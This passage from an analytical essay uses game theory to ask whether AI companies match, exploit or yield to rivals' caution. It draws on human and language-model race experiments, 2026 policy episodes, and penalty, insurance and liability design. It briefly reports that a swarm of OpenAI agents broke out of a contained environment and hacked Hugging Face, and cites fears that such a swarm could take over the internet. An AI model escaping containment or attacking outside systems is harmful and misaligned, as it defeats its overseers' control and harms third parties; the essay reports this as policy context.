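Part of this association may come from differences between pairs. In another of the paper's regressions, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the coefficient on the rival's last move for a player who had just been safe is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. A pair may play unsafely throughout because one player provoked the other early on, or because both players already liked to race.

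The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. People who were behind chose unsafe moves more often, but in the fullest regression this pattern holds for players who had just been safe against a safe rival. It is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for the player's first move. The summed coefficients suggest that players who had just been unsafe were instead more likely to be unsafe again if they were ahead. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so position is partly a result of recklessness.

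### Why the race rewarded matching

These results fit a coordination game better than a hawk-dove game, but the experiment could not have refuted the hawk-dove model in general because it did not use hawk-dove payoffs. An unsafe move earned 1.4 more than a safe one in every round, whatever the rival did. Two unsafe players earned 2 each, twice as much as two safe players, and the rules imposed no special penalty when both were unsafe.

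Under the risk rule, a player could even earn more by matching the rival than by always being safe or always being unsafe. If the rival is always unsafe and the maximum risk is 90%, a player who is also unsafe from the start ties for first place and can expect to earn 6.8, allowing for the risk of a setback. A player who is always safe loses the race and can expect 5.4. A player who is safe once and then copies the rival can expect 16.6, because that player stays half a step behind, collects nearly the same income in each round and never faces the setback.

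People who matched their rivals may therefore have been following their own interest, as the students did when they yielded in a game that rewarded yielding. The race experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that if AI companies face similar payoffs, each company's caution will depend on its rivals' caution, and recklessness can spread between them.

### Language models in the same race

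Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the race to language models in August 2026. The payoffs and the three levels of risk were the same. The two-player comparison covered seven models, and each model controlled both companies in a race. This table compares six of them with the human players:

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Players who resembled the cautious human type | Weight of the rival's last move in predicting the next one |
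|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56% | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 7% |

Players from most of the models varied much less than people did. Nearly every GPT-5-nano player was cautious, while the Gemini models hardly ever produced a cautious player. People covered almost the whole range from always safe to always unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its next move.

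Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in essentially every decision at the lowest risk and in essentially none at the highest. Its 43% in the last column is misleading because the two companies behaved alike only in response to the risk level, which the rival's last move merely reflected.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. These differences can't be attributed to the number of rivals alone, because the payoffs changed too. More companies shared a fixed market of 4 a round, while safety still cost each company 1, so two safe companies each earn 1 a round but five each lose 0.2.

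Instructions had a much larger effect than group size. Pham and colleagues told some models that the company's executive was cautious or fond of risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher, depending on the model, with the most daring description than with the most cautious one. Among people, measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to unsafe play.

It is less clear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got expected payoffs right 17% of the time. Other models may do much better, but a sensible-looking series of moves is weak evidence that a model has worked out the game.

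*GT-HarmBench* suggests that the description of the payoffs can change a model's advice. The 15 models it tested chose the action that was best for both sides together in 77% of the chicken scenarios, where mutual aggression is the worst outcome, and in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. DeepSeek V3.2 chose it in 87% and 8%, respectively. A company that asks a model whether to race may therefore get a different answer if it describes defeat, rather than a clash, as the worst outcome. In each scenario the model decided once, without seeing the rival's choice, so the results do not show whether a model would yield when told that its rival is reckless.

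If two competing companies take advice from the same AI model, and it always gives the same answer in the same situation, it will make both cautious or both reckless. For just one of them to hold back, their situations must differ, for example because one is ahead, or the model must randomize its advice.

These experiments do not measure how AI companies behave. In the race, a model chose between two moves under fixed rules, while a company has investors, employees and regulators and can talk to its rivals. Cautious or reckless play by Claude or Gemini is also not evidence that Anthropic or Google behaves the same way.

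### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines an AI race with a clash cost that a player can avoid by yielding. The race from the human experiment would need only a few changes. Keep the maximum risk at 10%, and have each player choose once, before the start, to be safe or unsafe throughout. If both choose unsafe, each pays a clash cost, K, out of a starting sum that a setback cannot wipe out. (Both players pay K, so it corresponds to half of C.) Leaving out the starting sum, the expected payoffs are:

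| | Against an unsafe rival | Against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | 61.2 − K | 109.4 |
| **Safe** | 5.4 | 59 |

Unsafe play is always the better reply to a safe rival. Safe play is the better reply to an unsafe rival only if K is above 55.8. Beyond that boundary, the predicted share of unsafe players is

50.4/(K − 5.4).

The experiment also needs a version in which yielding does not help. In that version, a safe player who meets an unsafe one also loses K. Both payoffs against an unsafe opponent then fall by K, so unsafe play remains the better reply however large K is.

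| Clash cost, K | Unsafe players if yielding avoids K | Unsafe players if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 65 | 85% | 100% |
| 80 | 68% | 100% |
| 110 | 48% | 100% |
| 200 | 26% | 100% |

If people simply become nervous when large losses are possible, unsafe play should fall in both versions. The hawk-dove model predicts a fall only in the first version, and only once K passes the boundary. Testing many payoff values in one study is practical, since Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) ran 48 variants of related games. Their results largely confirmed the theory, with some systematic deviations.

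An experiment could test how players respond to a rival's strategy by having the computer assign some players a strategy at random and tell their rivals what it is before they choose. With K at 80, someone facing an unsafe rival would expect to gain 5.4 by being safe and lose 18.8 by being unsafe. Someone facing a safe rival would expect to gain 59 by being safe and 109.4 by being unsafe. Players should therefore choose the opposite of their rival's strategy. The same people could then play with a risk of 60% and no clash cost, which makes the race a coordination game, and they should switch to matching their rival. Random assignment would also show whether one player's recklessness causes the other's.

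An experiment with five players would be closer to the AI industry. Each player would choose one policy for races against all four others and could revise it each period for many periods, with the first choices set at random. With K at 80, far-sighted players should settle at three unsafe and two safe. Players who copy the highest earner should all end up unsafe, even though each would then lose 18.8 per race. The experimenter could encourage far-sighted play by showing players what they would earn by switching, or copying by showing them what their rivals are earning. The experimenter could also track individual choices to see whether the same people stayed safe from period to period.

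In a final version, players could switch between safe and unsafe in every round, and two unsafe players would lose about 9 a round instead of 80 at once. The total loss would be similar over a race of average length, but players could leave a clash after losing only a small part of it. If the war of attrition describes this case better, clashes should become more common and players should earn less than when they had to commit for the whole race.

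## Comparing the prediction with what AI companies do

Nobody can assign AI companies a strategy at random, as an experimenter can with students. The nearest substitute is a moment when one company visibly becomes more or less careful and its rivals have to react. Their best reaction depends on the game:

| | A rival becomes more reckless | A rival becomes more careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeover by the reckless (prisoner's dilemma)** | Be reckless | Be reckless |
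| **Matching (coordination game)** | Be reckless | Be careful |
| **Stable mix (hawk-dove game)** | Be careful | Be reckless |

Telling the three apart takes episodes of both kinds, because in each column two of the games give the same answer. (A stable mix of fixed types is harder still to spot, since companies in it would not react at all.)

### Two rewritten safety policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for severe risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025, the company added a provision that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This allows OpenAI to match a rival's reduction in care, whereas in a hawk-dove game it would do best to take more care when a rival took less. The provision also doesn't fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which OpenAI would have no reason to wait for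 a rival before reducing its safeguards.

The provision stops short of a full match. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards on the more protective side. A company that follows a rival only part of the way narrows the gap without closing it, whereas in Polborn's model no developer stays more careful than the least careful one. The provision also permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards but doesn't require it to, and OpenAI makes no promise to add safeguards when rivals do. The provision might discourage recklessness, because a rival that expects OpenAI to follow has less to gain by going first.

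Anthropic changed its policy more sharply in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral 2023 commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. It warned that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace, and it argued that a developer pausing alone would lose its ability to do safety research. In the model's terms, Anthropic was claiming that S is below P, meaning that being cautious alone is worse than racing along with everyone else. If that is right, a hawk-dove mix is impossible.

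Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that month that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Time, Anthropic also promised in the new policy to match or exceed rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That condition resembles the pacing strategy of Fudenberg and Koh, in which only the leader slows down.

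A stable mix fits this change poorly, because it predicts that a careful company would value its caution more when rivals lack it. Takeover and matching both predict the change, but takeover explains less well why Anthropic made the promise at all and kept it for over two years. In the same month as the change, Anthropic also accepted the loss of government business rather than give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company can therefore become less cautious in one respect while giving up business to stay cautious in another.

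### Moonshot removes some hacking skill

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, after removing cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain (9.5 of 57.5 points).

A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have kept those points. In a coordination game, Moonshot would have cut them if its main rivals were also limiting their models' hacking ability. In a hawk-dove game, it would have cut them if enough of those rivals were not doing so. The result does not show which of these two cases occurred, because it is unclear which rivals Moonshot was watching.

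The sacrifice may also have been small. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a model on their own machines, so it cannot block harmful requests after release as a company that hosts its own model can. Removing dangerous material before release is one of the few precautions it has. By early December the model led other open-weight models on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted, so Moonshot had not lost its place in that market by removing the material. In all three games, a company can be careful when doing so puts it at almost no disadvantage.

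### OpenAI slows down first

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

A few weeks later, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported on August 18 in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company gave two reasons that day in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One was that a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework.

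When a leading developer becomes more careful, matching predicts that rivals will slow down too, while takeover and a stable mix predict that they will press ahead. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation the next day to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when all drivers must slow down, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement.

OpenAI's conduct was less clear than the word "pause" suggests. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown on the same day that the company reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. The pause also did not keep Astra off the market for long, as OpenAI had released version 6.2 by November.

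### Nine hours in September

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in AI capability. One reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since the summer. The other was his fear, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so, rather than halting development.

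He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The limits on speed would depend on other companies, and partly on governments, because some kinds of coordination raise legal problems.

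*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records when each CEO responded. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also promised to let evaluators in and said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption.

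At the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin described the companies' position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. But in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, that assurance wouldn't change what either company does, because each does better by being reckless even when its rival is certain to be careful. If the companies would slow down once they trusted each other, their problem is closer to a stag hunt, a coordination game in which assurance does matter.

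### Safety or protection for incumbents?

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that favor existing companies. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) took Anthropic's warning seriously but cautioned against using it as a pretext for entrenching American labs. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and Horowitz among those who worry that intervention would mainly protect existing companies and their profits.

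A common speed limit would preserve the existing order of companies even if no one lied about the danger. The fixed cost of evaluators and audits would also burden a newcomer more than an established company. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Support for a binding limit is weak evidence of which game the companies are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the hawk-dove game, each side prefers mutual caution to mutual recklessness, so a self-interested company could favor such a limit in any of them. Sacks's dare is a better test because it concerns what a company will do alone.

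### What had changed by December

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies made another promise by signing a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

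Conduct did change at the two companies with the most detailed public record, but by less than their leaders had proposed.

| Company | Pledge or proposal | Conduct by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators with employee-like access | Work with such evaluators has begun |
| OpenAI | The same | Agreements with four outside assessors |
| Anthropic | Slower gains in capability | Training of the next model delayed by at least six weeks |
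| Anthropic | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors | A voluntary wait of 14 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Shared measures for pacing | Both published data on their models' progress |

OpenAI's agreements with the assessors date from November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but said they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

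Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay freed staff who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training nine months after giving up its promise to pause, so an analyst who read only its policies would have predicted its conduct incorrectly.

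Häggström (2026) scorned the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Assuming six more generations of Claude before humans lose control, he calculated that the waits would add up to 84 days. He argued that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. In Tan's model, by contrast, a player gains no safety by waiting, because the rival is certain to deploy. The two positions differ partly on how much delay one company can achieve alone.

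Even a 14-day wait helps distinguish the hawk-dove game from a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would not wait at all unless waiting had some private benefit. Anthropic accepts a wait between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it would like the law to require, which suggests that its caution depends partly on how cautious others are.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, according to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The estimate, which followed an 11-week examination of the company's research, ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Suppose a six-week delay stopped all progress while it lasted. At double speed, a year with one such delay would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old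 pace, but at 1.1 times the old pace it would bring slightly less than a year did before.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding with Amodei's appeal. But the acceleration began before September, so it does not show that Anthropic exploited OpenAI's pause.

The clearest case of one company matching another is in disclosure. In November, Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. He suggested that each company commit not to pass certain levels until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Publishing a curve does not slow development, however. The Information's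 *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had also presented three pacing proposals to employees, and stressed how hard it would be to get every leading developer to agree.

### When rivals copy a popular practice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that caution spreads through a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

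Adding payoffs, which Amodei does not do, suggests that this is a different game from matching, despite the resemblance. Suppose that a cautious developer facing a reckless one attracts talent worth b, and that the reckless one loses the same amount. S rises by b and T falls by b, while R and P stay the same. The gain from recklessness against a cautious rival, T − R, falls by b, and the gain from caution against a reckless one, S − P, rises by b. If a reckless developer instead loses k whatever its rival does, the effect on these gains is the same, with k in place of b. If b is large enough, caution is the better choice against any rival. With V = 4 and C = 10, a talent effect of b = 1 reduces the reckless share from 40% to 20%.

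Companies that adopt a rival's safety practice may therefore have learned that the practice benefits them whatever others do. They would then keep it even if the company that started it gave it up, unlike in a coordination game.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same even as its safety practices spread. If so, the race to the top would make developers more careful at any given speed but would also speed them up.

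### Revenue and safety ratings

As of late 2026, there is little sign that competition is putting cautious companies out of business. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, which makes its revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million, and OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

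Investors have reacted inconsistently to restraint. AI stocks fell after the September appeals, but Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their $83 offering price in late November, rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning it announced the delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors view restraint.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or worse. The companies with the best grades were also among the strongest commercially. These grades came before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The institute is independent of the companies but not neutral, because it campaigns on AI risk.

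None of this proves that a cautious strategy survived. Of the three meanings of "driven out", revenue can rule out only failure and, less directly, retreat from the frontier. A company that has cut its safety work may have accounts just as healthy as one that hasn't, and the companies where Brundage saw outside testing get shorter all survived.

A high grade has a similar weakness, because the most careful company can keep its rank while the whole industry becomes less careful. Success may also lead to a high grade, if successful companies can afford more safety work. To see whether the cautious strategy survived, an analyst would need to track over time how long each company tests each model, how much computing power it gives to safety, and what it holds back even though releasing it would benefit the company.

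### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It mainly accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February 2026 decision. By their count, over 1,000 people signed within a week, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably did not all want the same remedy.

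Twelve days later, in the second part of his essay, Amodei defended the strategy that the signers had attacked. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record "validates the overall strategy". Mowshowitz thought the record was more mixed, because Anthropic had made some sacrifices for safety but had also made decisions that went the opposite way.

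Anthropic can be more careful than its rivals and still be unsafe. The hawk-dove model compares developers with each other, so the slower of two very fast companies counts as a dove. The signers applied an absolute standard. If a company that shared the top grade fails that standard, perhaps every frontier developer does, which would mean reckless developers have already taken over. The same companies still differ in caution relative to one another, and whether the more and less cautious ones can coexist in a stable mix remains an open question.

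### Other explanations for the same conduct

The Hugging Face incident could have slowed every company without any of them responding to another. Amodei urged each developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. In the model, such a shock raises k, the private cost of recklessness, and without a clash cost even a small rise in k can make every developer cautious. An observer who saw them slow down one after another could easily think they were matching each other. The drivers in Siegler's comparison also slow because of the flag, whatever the car in front does.

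The companies also faced political pressure to put safety first. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before release, and several states were already regulating AI developers. The midterm elections were weeks away when Amodei published his essay. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. OpenAI might have brought in outside assessors after the White House accord even if Anthropic had never made its pledge.

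Some safety work also improves the product, so a company may give up nothing by doing it. For example, fixing 18,000 security issues protects customers and trade secrets, and a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. Moonshot's cut is better evidence of a sacrifice in this respect, because it made the model measurably less capable.

Recklessness is also hard to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster. Pretraining loss is easier to share, but Kaplan points out that it does not depend on later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still use reinforcement learning to make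 its models more capable.

With so few companies, chance is hard to rule out. If three companies each tossed a coin to decide whether to follow a fourth, all three would follow it one time in eight. The agreement among the four leaders on September 12 is even weaker evidence, because they had read the same essay and faced the same politicians.

### How far the episodes separate the three games

| Episode | Fits best | Fits worst | Main reason for doubt |
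|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's provision, April 2025 | Matching | Stable mix | It permits a response but is not one |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Takeover or matching | Stable mix | Anthropic later delayed training anyway |
| Rivals' responses to OpenAI's pause, August to December 2026 | Matching | Takeover and stable mix | The same incident and politics affected everyone |
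| Moonshot's cut, October 2026 | None clearly | Takeover | The cut may have cost little |
| Exchange of loss curves, November and December 2026 | Matching | None clearly | Disclosure does not slow development |

Matching fits more of these episodes than the competing explanations do, and none of them shows a company becoming more careful because a rival had become less so. But the confounds make this evidence much weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst initially considers matching and the hawk-dove game's stable mix equally likely. If rivals would slow after OpenAI's pause nine times in ten under matching and twice in ten under a stable mix, seeing them slow raises the probability of matching from 50% to 82%. If the Hugging Face incident would have made them slow seven times in ten even under a stable mix, the probability rises only to 56%.

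Anthropic's delay may be a cleaner test because it is visible and costly and, by Amodei's account, did not follow an incident. If OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI use the six weeks to pull ahead, that will be evidence for takeover or a stable mix. If they postpone their own training runs without a new incident or law to explain it, the case for matching will be much stronger.

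## Working out what a mix means for risk and policy

In a stable mix, cautious developers can prosper while the public remains in almost as much danger as it would be without them. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 40% chance of being reckless. The chance that all five are cautious is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so at least one is reckless about 92% of the time. If a single reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, as in Polborn's model, the cautious ones do little to prevent it.

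Halving the reckless share to 20% reduces that chance only to 67%. To bring it below 10%, each developer would have to be reckless about 2% of the time.

Other harms grow with the average level of recklessness. Leaks of customer data, for example, should fall by about half if half as many products come from reckless developers. Clashes would fall by more because each one involves two reckless developers.

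| Chance that each developer is reckless | Harm that follows the average, compared with the first row | Contests that become clashes | Chance that at least one of five is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 16% | 92% |
| 20% | 50% | 4% | 67% |
| 10% | 25% | 1% | 41% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.25% | 23% |

If types are fixed, the figures in the last column are worse. In the earlier example with V = 4 and C = 10, two of five far-sighted developers are reckless, so the chance that at least one is reckless is 100%.

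Most catastrophes fall between these extremes, because a reckless developer won't necessarily cause one. If each reckless developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, lowering the reckless share from 40% to 20% cuts the total risk almost in half, from 9.6% to 4.9%. If the chance is 50%, the same change cuts the risk by only about two-fifths, from 67% to 41%. The more dangerous a single reckless developer is, the more a policy has to aim at having none. V and C don't measure that danger, since they cover what developers gain and lose, not what happens to everyone else.

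### The same penalty in different games

Let k be a reckless developer's expected penalty, which is the size of the fine times the chance of having to pay it. In the hawk-dove game, the reckless share is (V − 2k)/C, so a small increase in the penalty has a small effect. With V = 4 and C = 10, a penalty of 1 halves the share from 40% to 20%, and a penalty of 2 brings it to zero.

With five far-sighted developers, the number of reckless ones falls from two to one when the penalty passes 0.75, and to zero only when it passes 2. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the drop from two to one may reduce the risk very little.

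The race that Abraham and colleagues modeled responds quite differently. Suppose that its two players are companies under the same law, with a gain from acceleration of g = 20 and a shared harm of c = 5. An expected penalty of k changes the two conditions to

T − R = 15 − k

and

S − P = k − 20.

A penalty below 15 has no effect, because recklessness is still the better reply to any rival. A penalty between 15 and 20 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. At 16, for example, an all-cautious field would stay cautious, but an all-reckless one would stay reckless, since a company that turned cautious alone would lose 4. The tipping point would be a reckless share of 20%, above which recklessness spreads and below which caution does. A penalty above 20 makes everyone cautious wherever the field started.

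The next table measures each penalty against the one that removes all recklessness, which is 2 in the hawk-dove example and 20 in RAND's.

| Penalty, as a share of the one that removes all recklessness | Hawk-dove: reckless share | RAND's race: reckless share, starting from all reckless | RAND's race: reckless share, starting from all cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
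| 80% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| 95% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Just over 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A regulator that raised penalties gradually in RAND's race would see no improvement until the end, and might conclude too early that penalties don't work. But once a penalty of 21 had made every company cautious, the regulator could lower it to 16 and they would stay cautious. In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, the reckless share would rise again as soon as the penalty fell.

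Paying cautious developers k has the same effect on these choices as charging reckless ones k, because only the difference between the two strategies' payoffs matters. Whoever funds the reward bears its cost. Han and colleagues found in their 2020 model that punishment can suppress risk-taking even when the risk is worth taking, and that rewards avoid this drawback.

### Adding cautious companies

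Suppose a philanthropist, worried about AI, funds five careful companies. They enter a field of ten developers, four of them reckless, playing the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 10 as before.

At first the reckless share falls from 40% to 4/15, or 27%. With fewer reckless rivals to clash with, a reckless developer now earns about 0.67 more per contest than a cautious one. Cautious developers then switch to being reckless until the reckless share is back at 40%, or six of the fifteen. There are now nine cautious developers, up from six, but the number of reckless ones has also risen from four to six. If each reckless developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the philanthropist has raised the chance of at least one catastrophe from 18.5% to 26.5%.

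Forbidding the newcomers to be reckless would not help, because two of the original companies would become reckless instead. Adding fifteen newcomers under this rule would make all ten original companies reckless.

This result assumes that the newcomers bring new business, so that each contest is still worth 4. If fifteen companies have to share the market that ten shared before, V falls by a third. The stable share of reckless developers is then 27%, or four of the fifteen, so the philanthropist hasn't changed their number.

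In a coordination game, the same five companies could make everyone cautious. With g = 20 and c = 30, RAND's race has a tipping point at a reckless share of one third. Before the five arrive, four of a cautious developer's nine rivals are reckless (44%), so it does better by turning reckless. Afterwards, four of its fourteen rivals are reckless (29%), so it does better by staying cautious. The reckless developers, who each have three reckless rivals out of fourteen, also do better by becoming cautious. UChicago Harris (2026) reports a similar effect in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a public project that puts safety first can encourage private companies to be more careful.

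A funder therefore needs some idea of how existing companies respond to a careful rival before paying for a new careful company. In a prisoner's dilemma, the funder would have to keep supporting the new company, because it would earn less than its reckless rivals.

### Promising to be cautious

In the hawk-dove game, a developer that promises to be cautious whatever happens makes it safe for its rival to be reckless, and the rival takes advantage. With V = 4 and C = 10, two developers that each randomize earn 1.2 each on average. If one makes a binding promise of caution, the other can earn 4 by being reckless or 2 by being cautious, so it chooses recklessness, and the developer that made the promise gets 0. A binding promise to be reckless is profitable in this game because the rival then yields.

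In a coordination game, the rival follows the promise instead. The table compares the hawk-dove game with two versions of RAND's race, using the same payoffs as before, A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25.

| Game | Payoff to each before the promise | Rival's best reply | Payoff to the developer that promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-dove | 1.2 | Be reckless | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 5) | 55 | Be reckless | 35 |
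| Coordination game (c = 30), starting from both reckless | 30 | Be cautious | 60 |

A promise to be cautious only if the rival is also cautious works better. The rival then chooses between mutual caution and mutual recklessness, and mutual caution is better for both in all three games.

But the rival also has to believe the threat that comes with a conditional promise. In the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game, a developer facing a reckless rival does better by being reckless too, so it would want to carry out the threat. In the hawk-dove game, it would get −3 by carrying out the threat and 0 by yielding. A rival that knows this may ignore the threat and stay reckless. Companies in a hawk-dove game therefore have a greater need for an outsider, such as a court or regulator, to make the promise binding.

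An outsider can also impose one speed limit on everyone, which makes exploitation impossible as long as nobody cheats. In Gan's main scenario, the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A common rule with no limit on the delay reduces it to 6%, but companies may find the 12-month limit easier to accept.

### Liability and insurance

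Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its own recklessness causes. It lowers T and P, which raises k. If two reckless developers cause extra harm because they hurry each other, liability for that extra harm also raises C.

Bankruptcy caps k, just as it caps C. Suppose a reckless developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the owners expect to lose only $1 billion, so liability covers a fifth of the harm. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

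Insurance might close part of this gap, because a company pays the premium before any accident happens. But an insured company also has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout finds that insurers are most promising as a way to reduce overall harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, where ordinary market pressure is weak. Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or charge it according to its own risk.

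For frontier AI, Trout favors a narrow legal duty to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, the few large developers would use one specialized mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The law would also stop a company from meeting the duty with an insurer that it alone owns.

Whether such a mutual changes the game would depend on how it sets its premiums. Suppose it has five members and one becomes reckless, adding 10 to expected claims. If members share the cost equally, the reckless one pays only 2, so its k is a fifth of the harm. The other four also pay 2 each, whether they are cautious or reckless themselves, so the charge doesn't affect their choice, but it gives them a good reason to monitor one another. If premiums follow each member's own risk, the reckless one pays all 10.

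### Audits

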